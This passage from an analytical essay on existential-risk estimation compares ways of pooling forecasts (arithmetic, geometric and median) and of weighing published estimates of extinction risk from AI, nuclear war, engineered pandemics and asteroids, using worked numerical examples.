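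In most experiments on unpacking, people gave a category a higher total when it was divided into parts. With geometric pooling, dividing a category lowers the combined total if the judges disagree about how the risk is split among the parts. The two effects could cancel out, but there's no reason to expect them to be the same size.

Pooling each category as a separate yes-or-no question doesn't fix the problem. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds then gives 4.04% for A, 4.04% for B and 90% for neither, which add up to 98.08% instead of 100%.

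The choice of period can also change the combined estimate. Suppose one judge thinks a risk is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.01% a year, both constant. Averaging the annual risks and then converting the result to a century gives about 40%. Converting each judge's figure to a century first and then averaging gives about 32%. With the geometric mean of odds, the first order gives 9.6% and the second gives 11.7%. An assessor should therefore choose the period and the categories before pooling, and use the same ones for every risk.

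### Updating on new evidence

The main theoretical argument for geometric pooling is that it is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose two judges put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and 1%, and then a warning sign appears that both consider nine times as likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 50% and 8.3%, and pooling those by the geometric mean of odds gives 23.2%. Pooling the original probabilities first and then updating on the warning sign also gives 23.2%.

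A group that combines its answers with the arithmetic mean could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on whether it pools them before or after updating. Pooling the updated answers gives 29.2%, while updating the pooled answer gives 34.4%.

Rules that avoid this are called externally Bayesian. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that geometric pooling has this property if the judges' weights add up to one, and cites a proof that no other kind of rule in a broad class has it. Extremising loses the property because it counts the shared evidence *a* times. The median has it for a single yes-or-no question with an odd number of judges, because evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the same judge in the middle.

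A good defense of the arithmetic mean is that the inconsistency comes from keeping the judges' weights fixed. If you use the mean because you don't know which judge is right, the warning sign should also change how much you trust each of them. The judge who said 10% considered the sign more likely than the other judge did, so that judge deserves more weight once it appears. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule raises that judge's share from 50% to 62.5%, and the weighted mean of the new answers is then 34.4%, the same result as pooling first.

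*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) states that no formula for pooling estimates can have both the marginalisation property and the externally Bayesian property. It also cites critics, including Dennis Lindley, who don't think this matters much, because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. Their view is reasonable if the number only summarises a survey, but less convincing if a government will act on the number as though it were a belief.

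For ranking categories, the marginalisation property seems more important to me than the ability to update, because people divide risks into categories in many different ways.

The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer default when a comparison adds up or divides categories, provided readers can also see how much it depends on the highest answers.

### Medians that don't add up

The median doesn't have the marginalisation property either. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction added up to less than their median for the total, but medians can also add up to too much:

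| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Second | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 2.1% |
| **Median** | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.1% |

In this table, each forecaster dismisses a different risk, and the category medians add up to 3%. The middle answer in each column can come from a different person, so a row of medians may describe a view nobody holds. Arithmetic means don't have this problem. They are 0.7% for each risk, which adds up to 2.1%.

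A ranking by medians can also contradict most of the judges. Suppose one judge gives category A 3% and category B 2%, a second gives them 1% and 0.5%, and a third gives them 0.1% and 5%. The medians are 1% for A and 2% for B, but two of the three judges think A is larger. To compare the categories, an assessor should calculate each judge's ratio of A to B before pooling the estimates. The ratios here are 1.5, 2 and 0.02, with a median of 1.5.

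### What a single figure hides

FRI published the XPT's individual forecasts, and they vary far more than the medians suggest. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Estimates for nuclear war generally varied a little less, but still by factors of hundreds or more.

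Some of this spread has no practical importance, since hardly anyone would act differently if a risk were 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a billion. But if ten of the 88 superforecasters lowered their answers from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds for the whole group would fall by more than half. The arithmetic mean would barely move, but it is very sensitive to high answers. One superforecaster who answered 50% would add 0.57 percentage points to the group's mean, which is more than the group's median.

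Panels with very different views can produce the same pooled estimate. On one panel, all 100 people might put a risk at 1%. On another, 49 people might say 0.01%, two might say 1% and 49 might say 50%. The median is 1% for both panels, and the geometric mean of odds also gives about 1% for both. However, the arithmetic mean is 1% for the first panel and 24.5% for the second.

Publishing the quartiles, the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, would reveal the difference. Both are 1% for the first panel, but they are 0.01% and 50% for the second. When comparing two categories, organisers should also report how many people ranked each one higher. If 45 of 88 forecasters put AI above nuclear war and 43 put it below, a pooled ratio of five to one would falsely suggest agreement.

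## When methods disagree about the same category

A pooling rule is useful only if everyone has answered the same question, which often isn't true of published estimates. The estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of millions.

### Estimates side by side

Michael Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk in a spreadsheet and converted many of the totals to a common period. For example, John Leslie's 30% risk of extinction over five centuries comes to about 7% per century. Converting the periods doesn't make every estimate comparable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, which is an expected loss of value, not the probability of an event. He also warned that he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again.

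The next table lists the estimates that are easiest to match. The 2008 figures are medians from a survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. James Fodor wrote a critical review of Ord's book, and Vasco Grilo writes about extinction risk on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo's figures and the power-law figure are annual risks multiplied by 100.

| Source | Outcome and period | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | AI |
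|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse, 100 years | 0.005% | 0.0001% | 0–10% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws, 2017 | Extinction, 100 years | – | 0.019% | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction (existential catastrophe for AI), 100 years | – | 0.0002% | 0.05% |
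| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Grilo, 2024 | Extinction, 100 years | 0.00000006% | – | 0.1% |

Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for engineered pandemics may be a copying slip, because Aird's spreadsheet has the same 0.0001% for natural ones.

If we leave out the zero in Pamlin and Armstrong's range, the highest estimate for AI is 200 times the lowest. The factor is 33,000 for engineered pandemics and about 17 million for nuclear war. The estimates agree best about AI, the risk with the least data, probably because every AI estimate in the table relies on somebody's judgement, while some of the others use historical death tolls. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers. The narrower range for AI is therefore little reason to trust those estimates more.

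### The case for a much lower nuclear risk

Grilo argues in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024) that forecasters have greatly overestimated the chance of extinction from nuclear war. He makes two estimates of the annual risk and takes their geometric mean. One multiplies three factors:

- a 1.31% chance each year that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from a Metaculus forecast
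- a 4.22% chance that this leads to a worldwide shortage of calories, from a simulation of smoke and harvests
- a 1 in a million chance that the shortage leads to extinction

The product is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. For the other estimate, in *Can a war cause human extinction* (2024), Grilo fitted 111 kinds of distribution to the deadliest years of war since 1816. The median result of the 100 that fitted best was 1 in 16 trillion a year. The geometric mean of the two estimates is about 1 in 170 billion. The superforecasters' median for the years to 2050 implies an annual risk 600,000 times that mean. Some forecasters may agree with Grilo, since 10 of the 161 who answered gave a probability of exactly zero.

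The 1 in a million figure is a weak point. Grilo chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter objected that this is the ordinary extinction rate for mammals, when the calculation needs the rate for a species short of food. Grilo replied that humans normally produce so much spare food that only a famine would put them in the position of a typical mammal. His figure might be roughly right, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. He also cites the climate scientist Luke Oman, who guessed a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of extinction, though for a war that put nearly twice as much soot into the stratosphere as Grilo's threshold for a food shortage.

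Grilo's estimate from past wars depends almost entirely on how he pools the models. Using the arithmetic mean of the same 100 distributions instead of the median raises the annual risk by a factor of about 20 billion, to 0.132%. The arithmetic mean makes most sense when at most one of the distributions can be true, as is the case here. Grilo accepts this in theory but points out how much one model can change the result. The 33 best-fitting models have a mean of about 1 in 9 trillion, and adding the next one raises it to 1 in 155,000. He thinks a model that makes an implausible prediction should get less weight.

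Grilo has a useful check for implausible predictions. A power law fitted to the wars gives an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year, but it also implies that a war that kills a tenth of humanity in one year has about a 15% chance of killing everyone. Stephen Clare, who had used a similar power law to estimate a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century, agreed that 15% seemed high and that his estimate might be about ten times too high. He still thought Grilo had overcorrected, because new weapons and global alliances have changed how large wars can become and about a third of the data is from before 1900.

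Another commenter asked about applying the method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. The method would make an impact that killed a billion people look almost impossible, although craters show that very large asteroids hit the Earth. Grilo replied that extrapolation suits wars better, because by his estimate the worst year of war killed 0.3% of humanity, whereas asteroids have killed almost nobody.

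The debate continued in *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?*, where Grilo compared a war that kills everyone to a person tall enough to reach the Sun. Nobody gives such a person even a one in a billion chance, although heights that extreme are far outside the data. A commenter, Linch, answered that we have several separate reasons to rule it out, including muscle strength, food, oxygen and lifespan. A bell curve fitted to ordinary heights would also nearly rule out a man of 242 cm, but several people have grown taller than that. Grilo could fairly reply that he fits only the extremes, which would have avoided this mistake. But he has no evidence comparable to the physical limits on height to show that the curve for wars keeps its shape. In a later analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, his results varied greatly with the fitting method.

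Some critics accept that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone but think Grilo is measuring the wrong outcome. A war could destroy international cooperation, release secret stocks of bioweapons, or leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI. Ord's estimate covers permanent losses of this kind and Grilo's doesn't, so part of the gap between them comes from different definitions. Grilo's estimate also covers only 2025 to 2050, and extending it to a century assumes there will be no new arms race. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* notes that the world once had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons and could afford far more in another one.

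### Allowing for mistakes in the analysis

A calculation of risk assumes that its own argument is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the result. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe given not A) × P(not A)

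In one example, a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

The estimate of 1 in 300 million per century for extinction from asteroids, which Stern preferred to Ord's, can show how much the assumptions matter:

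| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Risk per century if it is wrong | Overall risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million (Ord's estimate) | 1 in 231 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 (every asteroid over 5 km kills everyone) | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 5.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 997,000 |

The bottom row is too pessimistic. Humanity's long survival suggests that all natural risks together are probably below about 1 in 870 per century, and asteroids are unlikely to make up nearly all of that. The row with a 1 in 100 chance of error is more reasonable, because the least certain part of the analysis is how large an asteroid must be to kill everyone. Grilo takes an even lower figure from Salotti, 2.2 in a trillion per century, which counts only comets more than 100 km across that arrive with less than five years' warning. Someone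 who thinks there is a 1% chance that a 5 km asteroid would kill everyone can't use either figure without adjusting it.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculations. The chance that an argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

For asteroids, the theory is mainly the physics of gravity, which is very well established, but the model also includes a much weaker assumption about what people could survive. The calculations can be wrong too. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100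 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so 1 in 1,000 is a rather low estimate of the chance of error.

If there is a 1% chance that Grilo is wrong and the superforecasters are right, the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 28 million a year, or 6,000 times his estimate. If the superforecasters are right, his model misses 99.9998% of the risk, which he finds hard to believe. One commenter replied that such a gap is normal for very small numbers. If a program that should print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, the calculated chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, but almost anyone would conclude that the program has a bug.

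The formula doesn't give the risk if Grilo is wrong, though. If that risk is 1 in a billion a year, a 1% chance that he is wrong makes the total less than three times his estimate. He also says that his 1 in a million chance of extinction after a food shortage already allows for unknown dangers. So the disagreement is mostly about how bad the unknown cases could be.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake in an argument can mean the true risk is lower than estimated, but when the estimate is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be much further above it than below it. A second, independent argument helps a lot, even though it could also contain a mistake. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000.

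Allowing for error changes small estimates much more than large ones, so it usually narrows the gap between two categories without reversing their order. If the risk from AI is 10%, it is 30 million times the risk from asteroids if the asteroid calculation is right, and about 600,000 times if allowing for error raises the asteroid estimate to 1 in 5.9 million.

### Are the most worrying risks just the hardest to analyse?

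The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noticed that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Ord's table gives AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks much higher probabilities than climate change, for which researchers have detailed models and evidence from past changes in temperature. Ord calls the case for AI risk the most speculative in his book.

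Garfinkel suggests that when people first hear about a plausible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance. About nine times out of ten, closer study would make them less worried. Their estimate therefore usually falls if they can study the risk, but stays near 10% if they can't. He doesn't think this is irrational, because until they can study the risk, they can't rule out that it is the one in ten that would look worse on closer study.

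This reasoning works only if that one case is bad enough. Someone's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have after learning more. If they expect their estimate to fall to 0.1% in nine cases out of ten, then

10% = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 99.1%

So the forecasters must expect near-certain disaster in the tenth case. If they would raise their estimate only to 20% in that case, their current estimate should be 2.1%. An assessor could ask forecasters for these numbers to check whether their caution is consistent.

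The high estimates may instead come from the method. Grilo suspects that people tend to answer between 1% and 99% when they don't understand how an event would happen, while a statistical model can easily give 1 in a trillion. If so, risks with no data will look larger simply because people have to guess.

Nuclear war provides a partial test, because people have estimated its risk both ways. The superforecasters' 0.074% is far above Grilo's figure, as this explanation predicts. But the power law he fitted to the same wars gives about 1.2% per century, well above the superforecasters' estimate, so using data doesn't reliably lower the result.

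Learning more about a risk doesn't always lower concern. Astronomers' surveys made asteroids look less dangerous, but the discovery of nuclear winter made nuclear war look more dangerous. The superforecasters judged extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and a difference in method can't explain that gap, since the same people judged both. They might still have started from too high a probability for an unfamiliar danger like AI. Caution seems a good enough reason to keep AI high on the list, but it can't justify a precise ratio between a guessed probability and a calculated one.

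### Ten methods and no winner

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on four criteria: how well the method uses the available evidence (rigour), how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use it, and how useful its results are for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness | Hazards studied |
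|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Existential risk in general |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | None |
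| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | General, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, general |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, general |
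| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | General |

Every method gets a low or very low rating on at least one criterion. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out that the methods with the best ratings for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness tend to be the hardest to use. The ratings are informal, and Beard and colleagues would rather match the method to the purpose than choose a single best one. They particularly want more structured elicitation for AI, where surveys are common.

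The last column shows a problem with ranking hazards. Researchers can study asteroids with astronomical models and pandemics with epidemiological ones, but for AI they mostly have to ask people. If one method tends to give higher numbers than another, a hazard's rank will depend partly on which method was used.

Grilo's comparison of nuclear war and AI shows how large this effect can be. He puts extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 1.7 million times his nuclear estimate. Both calculations use the 1 in a million figure from mammal species. For AI, he takes it as a starting estimate of the whole annual risk and raises it tenfold by judgement. For nuclear war, he multiplies it by the chances of a detonation and a food shortage, then averages the result with a much smaller number from past wars. If he had used the AI method for both, with the same tenfold adjustment, the two risks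 would be equal.

He treats them differently because many species have died out after meeting a new species, and he thinks advanced AI would resemble one, whereas future wars should resemble past wars. But as a commenter noted, someone could also extrapolate AI risk from deaths in factory and traffic accidents, since those involve machines. The result would be tiny, and hardly anyone would believe it. Both estimates therefore depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

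Tonn and Stiefel proposed showing the results of all the methods to a panel of experts before asking for their overall judgement. That would at least give every category the same final step. Beard and colleagues object that the panel could merge very different views into one, lose what was distinctive about each and introduce new biases. The extra work might also discourage people from doing the studies. Publishing each method's result beside the panel's answer would partly answer this objection, because readers could see what the panel had done with the evidence. As in a Delphi study, the experts should also write down their own estimates first.

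### A comparison that uses the same methods twice

A safer way to compare two categories is to apply the same set of methods to both, then vary the assumptions and see whether the ranking changes. The following example compares the risk of extinction from nuclear war and from engineered pandemics over roughly a century. It excludes Ord's estimates because they also cover other existential catastrophes.

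Two of the methods need some assumptions:

- **Power laws.** Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula gives 0.019% for biological war and terrorism. They assumed that bioweapons would cause 10% of wars with more than five billion deaths. If nuclear weapons cause 80%, the same formula gives 0.042% for nuclear war.
- **Causal models.** Barrett and colleagues' median for inadvertent nuclear war is 0.9% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a laboratory-made pandemic, taken at its geometric middle, gives about 0.95% a year for thirty laboratories. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of either event causes extinction.

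The other two methods are surveys that asked the same people about both categories:

| Method | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war ÷ pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws | 0.042% | 0.019% | 2.2 |
| Causal models | 0.090% | 0.095% | 0.95 |
| Conference survey, 2008 | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.01% | 7.4 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 0.30% | 0.53% | |
| **Median** | 0.082% | 0.057% | |
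| **Geometric mean of odds** | 0.13% | 0.078% | |

Pandemics are the larger risk by the arithmetic mean, but nuclear war is larger by the other two rules. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the 2008 survey. Including Ord's estimates would put pandemics ahead under all three rules, though only barely by the median (0.095% against 0.090%). So excluding his estimates affects the ranking as much as the choice of rule does.

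The next step is to change how the categories are divided. Suppose that in half of the nuclear wars with more than five billion deaths, somebody also releases bioweapons. The power-law row counts these wars as nuclear. Counting them as pandemics instead lowers nuclear war to 0.021% and raises pandemics to 0.041%, which reverses the order of the two categories in that row. Counting them as both makes the two categories almost equal.

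The 2008 survey's questions also differed in scope. They covered "nuclear wars" in general but only the "single biggest engineered pandemic", so the pandemic figure may be too low for the whole category.

Some of these changes reverse the order, so an assessor should report that the methods don't establish which category is larger. They should also publish the four ratios, from 0.5 to 7.4, and explain which assumptions reverse the order. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. Here, the assessor could give both categories a similar probability and state low confidence in their order. Baum adds that people can make some decisions without the numbers, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

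Published assessments that cover many hazards usually do only part of this. The UK register scores every risk on the same scale, but it isn't designed to assess extinction risk. Pamlin and Armstrong's report for the Global Challenges Foundation comes closer, because it uses the same outcome and period for every hazard it quantifies. They combined a literature review, workshops and their own judgement. Beard and colleagues found no transparent method behind the probabilities, and suggest using Delphi or IDEA for any update. The report also gives AI a range of 0% to 10%, so AI could be a smaller risk than nuclear war or up to 2,000 times as large.
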